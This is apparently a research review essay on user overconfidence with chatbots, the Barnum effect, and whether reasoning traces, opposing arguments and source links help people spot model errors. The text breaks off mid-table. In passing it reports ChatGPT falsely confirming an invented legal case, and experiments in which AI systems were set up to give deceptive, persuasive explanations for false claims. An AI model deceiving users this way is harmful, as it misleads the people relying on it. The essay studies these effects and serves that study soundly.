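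The figures for ChatGPT alone need some caution. The answers vary more than answers between 0 and 20 could, so a few people must have entered larger numbers. But in two of the four performance groups, the answers look normal and averaged 17.7 and 18.0 after the session. The estimates for working alone also suggest some ordinary overconfidence. In earlier research, the 3,543 people who took the same test without help solved 9.45 problems on average, though they may have differed from these participants in other ways.

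Most of the overestimate was there from the start. Participants expected to solve almost 16 problems before seeing any of ChatGPT's answers, and using it raised their estimate by only about half a point. ChatGPT's fluent explanations didn't create these high expectations, though they may have stopped participants from lowering them when the problems turned out to be hard. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

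Everyone in this study used ChatGPT, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the overestimate. The published version added a second study. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, about 500 people took part in the research, half with AI and half without, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that those with AI scored higher than those working alone but consistently overestimated their success. The same research group found a similar overestimate in a later experiment on what happens when a chatbot shows its reasoning.

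Logic problems may be a poor test of whether people mistake a chatbot's knowledge for their own, however. A participant who copies an answer from ChatGPT has little reason to think she has become better at logic. Someone who has just read a clear explanation of inflation has in some sense learned it, and will find it much harder to tell how much of it she could reproduce. The question about working alone also reminded participants that their own abilities were distinct from ChatGPT's, although a similar reminder did not remove the effect in Fisher's search experiments.

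*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a comparison closer to the one required. It divided 704 people into five groups, one without AI, and compared their predicted scores on a final six-question test with their actual scores. The paper's concern with lost skills suggests that people took this test without AI. If so, those who had mistaken the AI's ability for their own should have predicted too high a score. On average, however, every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

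Still, people with AI were less modest, as borrowed knowledge would predict. A test of only those two groups would barely pass the usual threshold for significance, but five groups make ten such pairs, and one can easily look significant by chance. People with and without AI were also about equally good at telling which of their answers were right, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75. If using AI inflates people's view of their own ability, the effect was small here.

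### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who overestimate a chatbot may also answer questions they would otherwise leave unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong, because such details rarely appear in the text used to train models.

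Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. In a replication that used answers saved from the first experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing:

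| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also measured confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI were right much less often.

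Financial incentives helped only a little. In Study 3, participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question, and those with AI consulted it less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and got more answers right. But the figures in the table imply that they still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for participants without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. The tool did prove unreliable, but participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail. Under these payments, it is worth answering whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI put their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so by their own estimate they should have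 answered. Their mistake was to trust the advice too much, so the experiments don't clearly show that they also became less willing to admit ignorance.

The fall in correct answers is more troubling. Across the three later experiments, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the model's. They trusted the model over themselves, which is almost the reverse of mistaking its knowledge for their own.

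In Study 4 the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and people declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to request the advice. Asking for advice evidently isn't needed to make people defer to a wrong answer, though it may have contributed to the chatbot group's overconfidence in Aslanov and Felmer's experiment.

The experiments don't show how people behave when the advice is usually right, which is the more common situation. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often got most of them right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a participant would earn about 48 cents over six questions by always following its advice and nothing by always declining it. But all three models failed the question about which vehicle Monica drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and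 a user who had just seen a model get the other five right would have little reason to doubt it.

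## The Barnum effect and theories that fit everything

Research on the Barnum effect began with a classroom trick that Forer (1949) described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*.

Bertram Forer, a psychologist in Los Angeles, had designed a questionnaire about people's hobbies, reading and ambitions. The 39 students in his introductory class asked to take it and have their personalities evaluated. A week later he gave each student a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

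The students rated the sketch and the questionnaire from 0 to 5 before they learned of the trick. On average, they gave the sketch 4.26 for revealing their basic characteristics and the questionnaire 4.31 for revealing personality. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, though some statements did much better than others:

| Statement, in brief | True | False | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
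| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You like some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| You are sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The students were probably right about most of these statements, since nearly everyone doubts a decision now and then. Forer argued that people differ in how strong their traits are, not in whether they have them, but the sketch did not indicate how strong each trait was.

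The students mistakenly credited the questionnaire for the sketch. Thirteen students gave the questionnaire a perfect 5, but only two in the class accepted all 13 statements in the sketch, so at least 11 students gave the top rating despite their own objections. The harshest critic accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

Psychologists later named the effect after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to offer something for everyone. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024) reports a much larger demonstration, in which 2,269 psychology undergraduates took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it on other people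 as future psychologists because it had seemed to work on them.

### What makes a vague description convincing

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews research on what strengthens the effect. Vagueness is the clearest factor. Some vague statements cover both possibilities, such as that someone is generally cheerful but sometimes depressed. Others describe what is typical of the person's group, such as telling students that studying isn't always easy. Few people would accept a specific claim such as that they have one brown eye and one grey one. Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible for accepting vague statements, which often do fit, especially when there is nothing to compare them with.

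Most researchers who compared favourable and unfavourable personality sketches found that people rated the favourable ones as more accurate. Vanity could explain this, but making a statement more or less flattering usually also changes how many people it is true of. For example, "You are well liked" may be true more often than "You are widely disliked".

Apparent personalisation is easier to study because researchers can change the label without changing the text. In several experiments, people rated a personality sketch as more accurate when they believed it was written specifically for them than when they believed it described people in general. A few others found no clear difference. Apparent personalisation is also the condition closest to a chatbot's reply, which answers the user's own question and often repeats some of her words.

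The authority of the source usually has only a small effect on how accurate people find a generic personality sketch. Inexperienced students who gave a friend such a sketch got an average accuracy rating of 4.05, compared with 4.38 for a professional psychologist in an earlier experiment. Whether people thought a computer or a person had scored their test also made no reliable difference. But people accept unfavourable feedback more readily from a high-status source. If this holds for chatbots, trusting a model may make users more likely to believe its criticism, with less effect on whether they believe its compliments.

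A description can also change how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which people who read a horoscope calling them dominant later rated themselves as more dominant than people whose horoscope said the opposite. A user who agrees with a chatbot's description of her may therefore be repeating what she has just read.

### Invented predictions from an AI

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would accept invented predictions attributed to an AI system. They asked 238 people to fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and to play a simulated investment game. Each participant then read invented predictions about their future investing, attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. A random half of the participants received favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones.

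People rated the predictions on seven-point scales. In the reference group for the analysis, favourable AI predictions scored 5.10 for validity. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower than AI predictions, while those from personality psychology scored about the same. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, and this gap did not clearly differ between the sources.

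The preference for AI over astrology may be reasonable rather than superstitious. Participants had just played a game that appeared to give the AI system data about how they invest, whereas a zodiac sign has nothing to do with investing. They were wrong to believe the AI predictions, but a system that really analyzed that data might well have been more accurate than a horoscope. The experiment included no real predictions, so it can't show whether people would have rated them higher than the fake ones.

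Participants' harsher judgement of unfavourable predictions is better evidence of a bias. The experiment assigned predictions at random, so the people who received favourable ones were not better investors on average. Lee's (2024) thesis on the same experiment, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful. But the favourable predictions may have been closer to the truth for most people, which is an old problem in research on flattery.

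People with a more analytic thinking style showed no sign of being more sceptical of AI predictions. The researchers combined a test of reasoning with a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, and each extra point on the combined score was associated with a 0.13-point rise in the perceived validity of the predictions. The plausible range, from −0.01 to 0.26, includes zero, so analytic thinking may be unrelated to perceived validity. For perceived reliability and usefulness, the estimated effect was close to zero.

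Paranormal beliefs mattered more. The estimates imply that the participant with the strongest paranormal beliefs would rate AI predictions about 1.6 points higher than the participant with the weakest. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but some people may give high ratings to everything, as some do when rating randomly generated wisdom.

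### When the model really knows something about the user

A chatbot's description of a user can feel personal because it draws on stored notes about them, and it may include details that would be wrong for almost anyone else. But the model can mix these details with guesses in the same confident prose.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models do this. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary people and asked for things such as a birthday gift or a description of the person's apartment. Another model sorted the 143,616 claims these responses made about the people. On average, 26% of a model's claims restated the facts and about a third were sensible one-step inferences from them. The remaining 42% went beyond the evidence, with individual models ranging from 35% to 49%. Most of these unsupported claims had no basis, and the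 rest relied on stereotypes about the person's job or background.

The rates range from 27% to 59%, depending on the task. It is hard to describe someone's apartment from three facts about her job and hobbies without inventing details, so ordinary conversations may contain less invention. Correct claims could also count as going beyond the evidence. Stereotypes will often be right, for much the same reason that horoscopes are. If a model tells a software engineer that he values efficiency, he will probably agree, and so would most other software engineers.

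Nobody in that experiment was reading about themselves. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version had a summary of the user's answers to a long survey, another had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third had neither. People rated the first two as much more personalised than the third, by 0.79 and 0.67 standard deviations, so they did notice real personalisation.

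Yet people felt no closer to the personalised versions and did not rate them as more competent or useful. After the first day, they were less willing to act on the personalised versions' advice than on the third version's, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

Akbulut and colleagues did not give anyone a chatbot that relied on another participant's survey, but *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for donation appeals. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than both generic and correctly personalised ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two studies. People evidently notice when a message is clearly meant for someone else, but a Barnum description avoids this because nothing in it could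 be clearly wrong.

Even a model with plenty of information about someone can appear to understand them better than it does. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot for a month, and a model then estimated their answers to a standard questionnaire about values. The estimates agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, although the model tended to overrate independence and underrate tradition. Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. But if most people rank their values in a similar order, a generic profile would also agree moderately with each person's answers. Comparing each estimate with the other participants' answers would show how much of the agreement was specific to the individual.

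### From descriptions to theories

Chatbots also write theories about things other than the user, such as her team, the economy or the nature of time. Applying the Barnum effect to these theories is an analogy, because psychologists appear to have tested it only on descriptions of people and predictions about them.

Forer's students reasoned that because the sketch fitted them, the questionnaire behind it must be good. A user who concludes that a theory must be true because it fits the facts is making the same kind of inference. Forer pointed out that contradictory assumptions can lead to the same prediction, so a successful prediction doesn't prove the assumptions behind it.

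How much a fit is worth depends on how often it would occur if the theory were false. Bayes' rule applies here as it does to fluency. If p is the probability that the theory is true before anyone checks it, and t and f are the chances that it seems to fit if it is true and if it is false, then

P(true | fits) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that a theory starts with a probability of 1% and would seem to fit 95% of the time if true. If it would also seem to fit 90% of the time if false, a fit raises its probability only to about 1.05%. If it would seem to fit only 5% of the time when false, the same fit raises it to about 16%. The difference grows when the theory fits several independent cases:

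| Chance of seeming to fit if false | After 1 fit | After 2 fits | After 10 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05% | 1.11% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 16% | 78% | over 99.9% |

It would take about 54 fits of the first kind to provide as much evidence as one of the second. A user could spend an evening finding 50 things that her theory explains and still have less evidence than one good test would have given her. If a chatbot supplies most of the examples and agrees with each of hers, she can easily mistake a large number of examples for strong evidence.

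A figure of 90% is close to Forer's result. In his study, 34 of the 39 students (87%) rated the sketch 4 or 5, even though the questionnaire had no influence on it.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot why he keeps changing jobs, and it answers that he is torn between security and growth. He could explain leaving a job by his desire for growth, staying by his desire for security, and indecision by the conflict between the two. The theory would seem to fit whatever he did, so its fit with his work history gives him almost no reason to believe it, though it may be true.

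The chatbot could instead have suggested that he leaves when a new manager takes over. If he left his last two jobs while still working for the people who hired him, this theory is probably wrong. If all five of his departures came within months of a change of manager, he has learned something. Obscure vocabulary makes a theory harder to test, because a reader who doesn't know what a term means can't tell what would contradict it.

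### Untestable theories and selective checking

A theory is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. The vague theory in the calculation is not quite unfalsifiable, because it would fail to fit 5% of the time if true and 10% of the time if false. A failure would halve its probability to about 0.5%, but the user will rarely see one. Some unfalsifiable theories don't seem to fit anything, such as the claim that an undetectable particle passes through the room every Tuesday.

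Even a testable theory can seem to fit everything if the user checks only for evidence she would have found anyway. The man who changes jobs could test the theory about new managers against the dates of his departures. If he merely remembers that he was often unhappy at work, the theory will seem to fit, but he would probably remember the same thing if it were false, so the memory does little to support it.

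Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. It can make even a precise theory seem to fit, because readers select the evidence themselves. In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a clear form of this bias among people in China who use AI for fortune-telling. Users often repeated a question with small changes until they got an answer that matched their expectations. The researchers interviewed 22 habitual users and studied 1,842 posts in online communities.

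Suppose that any one reply has a 30% chance of suiting the user. The chance that at least one of five replies suits her is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%

She will probably end up with a reply that fits, whether or not fortune-telling works. The interviews don't show how common this habit is among chatbot users. But anyone who keeps asking for a new explanation until one feels right is doing the same thing, even if each explanation is quite specific.

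### Would the theory fit someone else?

One way to test whether a fit means anything is to check whether the reader would accept the same theory if the chatbot had written it for someone else. Forer noted that researchers had already used such matching tests to check personality assessments, and that trained clinicians' interpretations of certain tests did fairly well, while nonstandard handwriting analysis did not.

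A user could run a simple version of this test with a few friends. Each person asks the same chatbot the same question about themselves. Someone then removes names and other identifying details from the answers and shuffles them, and each person tries to pick out their own. With five answers, a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

The test needs to leave out personal details, because it should show whether the theory itself is specific to the person, not whether the chatbot has attached personal facts to it. Simon Willison, for example, would have recognised ChatGPT's supposed insight about him at once because it mentioned his projects.

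People can also test a single answer by asking others whether it fits them. Suppose a chatbot gives a manager a theory of why her team misses deadlines, and nine out of ten other managers say it fits their teams too. Either the theory is true of most teams, or managers accept it whether or not it is true. In both cases, she learns very little from the fact that it seems to fit her team about what is different there.

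Some evidence suggests that such questions help. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which students rated a generic sketch as accurate but not unique to them. When asked, they recognised that it could apply equally well to their classmates. It is less clear that people make this distinction unprompted. No experiment appears to have tried the matching test on theories written by language models.

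The test can also mislead. In two experiments that Dickson and Kelly describe, students chose between their real personality profile and a reversed version of it. Final-year and graduate students reliably chose the real one, but second-year students did so in only one of the experiments. Someone who can't pick out her own description may not know herself very well, so a close friend might be a better judge. An explanation that fits many people can also still be useful. For example, a chatbot's advice to stop drinking coffee in the evening can help a poor sleeper even if it would also help her neighbour.

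When a theory isn't about a person, the user can swap the facts instead. She could start a new conversation, give the chatbot the theory with invented results opposite to the real ones, and ask whether the theory explains them. If it seems to explain the invented results just as well, its fit with the real ones is little evidence for it. But a chatbot that agrees too readily might stretch even a good theory to fit, so she should also write down beforehand which results the theory rules out.

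## Shown reasoning, opposing arguments and sources

Chatbots usually add something to an answer, such as some of their reasoning, an explanation of why the answer is right, or links to web pages. Designers hope these additions will help people notice mistakes, but the additions could just make every answer more convincing.

To find out whether shown reasoning, opposing arguments or sources help people recognise a model's mistakes, researchers have to look at right and wrong answers separately. These additions help only if they widen the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept.

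### What a model's account of its reasoning is

Many models now write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before the answer. The model reads the trace as it writes the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. When a model explains its answer afterward, it writes the explanation to fit an answer it has already given. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the trace instead of the full text.

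Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that after-the-fact explanations do not really explain the model's behaviour. When asked to explain an answer, a model just predicts more text, with no access to the computation that produced the answer. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and could be found in legal databases.

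Traces can also be inaccurate about how a model reached its answer. But a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need a faithful account of that process, as long as she can tell good reasoning from bad. For example, a valid proof shows that a theorem is true, however the model came up with it.

### Reasoning traces and logic problems

Fernandes and colleagues also tested reasoning traces in their experiment on ten logic problems, in which people with a chatbot's answers overestimated their scores. Of the 559 participants, 187 saw only the chatbot's answers, 183 saw the full trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer, and 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

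| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| AUC for confidence in their own responses | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The summaries raised people's trust in the chatbot but didn't help them solve more problems or recognise their own mistakes. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because GPT-5 supplied the answers both with and without summaries. The extra trust was unwarranted on these problems, since participants who saw summaries rated their confidence in the chatbot's answers at 77 out of 100 on average, and the researchers had chosen problems it got right only half the time.

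People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only answers, but rated their own performance just as highly. Their larger overestimate therefore came from a drop in performance that they didn't notice.

The traces may have led people to follow the chatbot more closely, since the average score of those who saw them was not far above the chatbot's own score of 5. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 35% of this group said they relied on it as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. About one in ten found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

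However, the full traces came from a different model, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's complete traces. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model's reasoning might still have been more confusing, or more misleading when it was wrong. The button was another difference between the groups, although it was supposed to help by giving people a chance to think first. A fairer test would compare one model's full traces with summaries of the same traces.

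### Does enjoyment explain the overconfidence?

Fernandes and colleagues think fluency explains part of their result. In their view, a smooth, coherent trace makes the interaction more pleasant, and people take this pleasantness as a sign that they are doing well.

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other variable. Here the path runs from traces to enjoyment to overestimation. The analysis multiplies the effect of full traces on enjoyment by the link between enjoyment and overestimation among people with the same kind of trace and the same level of trust. In standard deviations, this gives

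0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07

The full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group. A standard deviation of overestimation was about two problems, so the path through enjoyment comes to roughly 0.14 problems, or about a fifth of the difference. The path through trust was smaller and could easily be due to chance, so most of the difference passed through neither enjoyment nor trust.

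The indirect effect through enjoyment was about as large for summaries. But the total difference in overestimation between the summary and answer-only groups was only 0.22 problems, which could be due to chance.

Even the small effect of enjoyment is weak evidence for fluency. The enjoyment scale covered qualities such as interest, excitement and novelty, not how easy the text was to read. The same questionnaire had a second scale for qualities such as clarity and ease of use, which are closer to processing fluency, but the researchers did not include it in the analysis.

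The direction of causation is also unclear. The researchers randomly assigned the traces but not how much people enjoyed the chatbot, and people rated it after they had finished. Those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed using it more for that reason. Enjoyment and trust were also strongly correlated (0.65), so their effects are hard to separate.

A more basic problem is that the full-trace group's estimate of its score was almost exactly the same as the answer-only group's. If pleasant traces had given people a higher opinion of their performance, the full-trace group's estimate should have been higher. The pleasant feeling might have kept people from noticing that they were doing worse, but the experiment can't show this.

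### Arguments for and against an answer

Sarkar suggests that when users ask for an explanation, a chatbot could instead offer arguments for and against its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a test of this idea with five groups of 25 people. Each person saw a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and judged whether each answer was right. Four were, and each correct judgment earned 25 cents. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter but would mostly have been unable to solve the problems themselves.

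One group saw only the answers of the model DeepSeek R1. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation, written afterward, of why the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
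| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support only part of this. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was just as large with full traces, which led them to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. One-sided explanations also widened this gap, even though they were the most misleading addition.

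The differences are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, the estimated odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments on both sides, with a plausible range of 1.11 to 2.70. With full traces, the odds were 1.40 times as high as with both sides, but the range of 0.90 to 2.19 includes no difference. The odds of judging an answer correctly were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with both sides (0.53 to 0.97).

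A simpler comparison of the percentages gives weaker support for showing arguments on both sides. The share of wrong answers accepted differed by 11 points between one-sided explanations and arguments on both sides. This is a small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's h of 0.22), and the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Arguments on both sides may well be better than one-sided explanations, but this experiment doesn't show that they are better than full traces.

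Participants were poor judges of which additions helped them. They most often said that the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time), although the model that wrote these explanations had played no part in producing the answers. They said the same of the actual traces only 57% of the time. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they called it helpful (56% versus 67%). People may call a trace helpful because it has already convinced them, so helpful traces don't necessarily cause mistakes.

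Arguments against an answer can be useful even when the answer is right. In one example from the study, the model correctly evaluated an integral. The arguments against its answer mentioned possible errors, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but identified no actual error. A careful reader could take the weakness of these objections as a sign that the answer was right.

### When the other side costs more than it saves

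An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit from showing both sides, but also a clear drawback. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, with 20 claims each. One was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons". The claims came from a game in which players tried to fool one another, and half were false. Some participants saw a GPT-3.5 explanation that called the claim true or false, and others saw two explanations side by side, one of why it was true and one of why it was false. The rest saw Wikipedia passages, passages with the one-sided explanation, or only the claim.

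The one-sided explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time. Participants' accuracy depended heavily on whether the verdict was right:

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
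| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when the one-sided explanation would have been wrong, and lowered it by 14 points when it would have been right. Which is better overall therefore depends on how reliable the model is. If q is the share of its verdicts that are right, people's expected accuracy is

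one side: 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q)

both sides: 0.73q + 0.56(1 − q)

People would judge equally well with one-sided explanations and with both sides if the model were right 60% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would get 84% of their judgments right with one-sided explanations and 72% with both sides. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable model's explanations in the same way, but it shows why an experiment in which the model is often wrong can make opposing arguments look more helpful than they would be in everyday use.

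Part of this drawback probably came from the study's design. People who saw both sides weren't told which one GPT-3.5 favoured, so they lost the benefit of a verdict that was usually right. In the later study of exam problems, people still saw the model's answer along with the arguments on both sides. They accepted right answers no less often than with the answer alone, but less often than with a one-sided explanation.

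GPT-3.5 sometimes couldn't or didn't argue for the side it was told to defend, which also gave participants a clue that newer models might not. As a result, people said in 27% of the comments the researchers analysed that both explanations had reached the same conclusion. At other times, GPT-3.5 invented evidence. When it was given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the explanation against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, while the one in favour repeated the false one. A model that is better at defending false claims could make the two sides harder to tell apart.

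Each group had only 16 people, so these estimates are rough. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people did about as well with the Wikipedia passages as with the opposing explanations, and when it was right, they did if anything better with the passages. But they took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation.

### Links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested sources presented as chatbots usually present them, as links below the answer. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered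 correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than the right ones.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a useful addition should. This difference in the effect of sources on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

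However, 189 of the 308 participants didn't click any source links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Just including links also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answers on those questions from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said they found an answer more credible because it came with sources.

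The benefits could be smaller with a real chatbot. In this experiment, the researchers had told ChatGPT to defend Theta's wrong answers, but the sources were real and mostly accurate, and they often contradicted those answers. When a chatbot makes a mistake on its own, it may have taken the mistake from the page it links to, and checking that page would only confirm it.

Sources are also of limited use when the answer is a theory. A page about project management might confirm that overloaded teams often miss deadlines, but it can't show that overload is why a particular team misses them.

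### Explanations that contradict themselves

Contradictions can also reveal that an explanation is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

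People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions with contradictory explanations might have been easier. But Si and colleagues similarly found that when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they said in about 41% of cases that it had contradicted itself.

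It is encouraging that people sometimes noticed the problem even though these explanations were fluent, but about seven in ten still accepted the wrong answer. Noticing that 213 million is not two thirds of 430 million takes only simple arithmetic, whereas a novice may be unable to find a contradiction in a long argument about physics. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

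### Explanations for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied how AI-generated explanations for wrong conclusions affect people's beliefs. They asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then received feedback from an AI system and could change their ratings. Some of the feedback was honest, and some was deceptive, labeling a true statement false or a false one true. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

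In one study, deceptive explanations made people believe false news headlines more, and true ones less, than deceptive verdicts alone did. They also changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did.

Another possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change people's ratings, if those ratings were better than chance to begin with. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point, but a deceptive explanation could move her down by three. This doesn't explain why a deceptive explanation was more effective than a deceptive verdict alone, which had just as much room to change ratings.

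Danry and colleagues also distinguished between explanations that would support their conclusion if they were true and explanations that only seemed to support it. People found the second kind less credible, which fits the evidence on contradictions. That skepticism protects people only from badly reasoned arguments, because a logical explanation can still rest on an invented fact.

The researchers tested whether careful thinkers were less likely to be misled by deceptive explanations. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), they gave participants three questions like the bat-and-ball problem and asked how much they trusted the AI system. Neither higher scores nor lower trust reliably protected participants.

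### Showing which claims have support

If most people don't open links, an interface could check the claims and display the result. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel beside the text that listed some sources and showed how many of the text's claims had been verified. They asked 81 people to rate short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 ("completely fabricated") to 10 ("completely factual"). Some texts were accurate, and others were equally polished inventions, with details such as an emperor of the fictional Hua dynasty. Each person saw one text with nothing added, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with the panel.

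| Shown with the text | Rating of true texts | Rating of false texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
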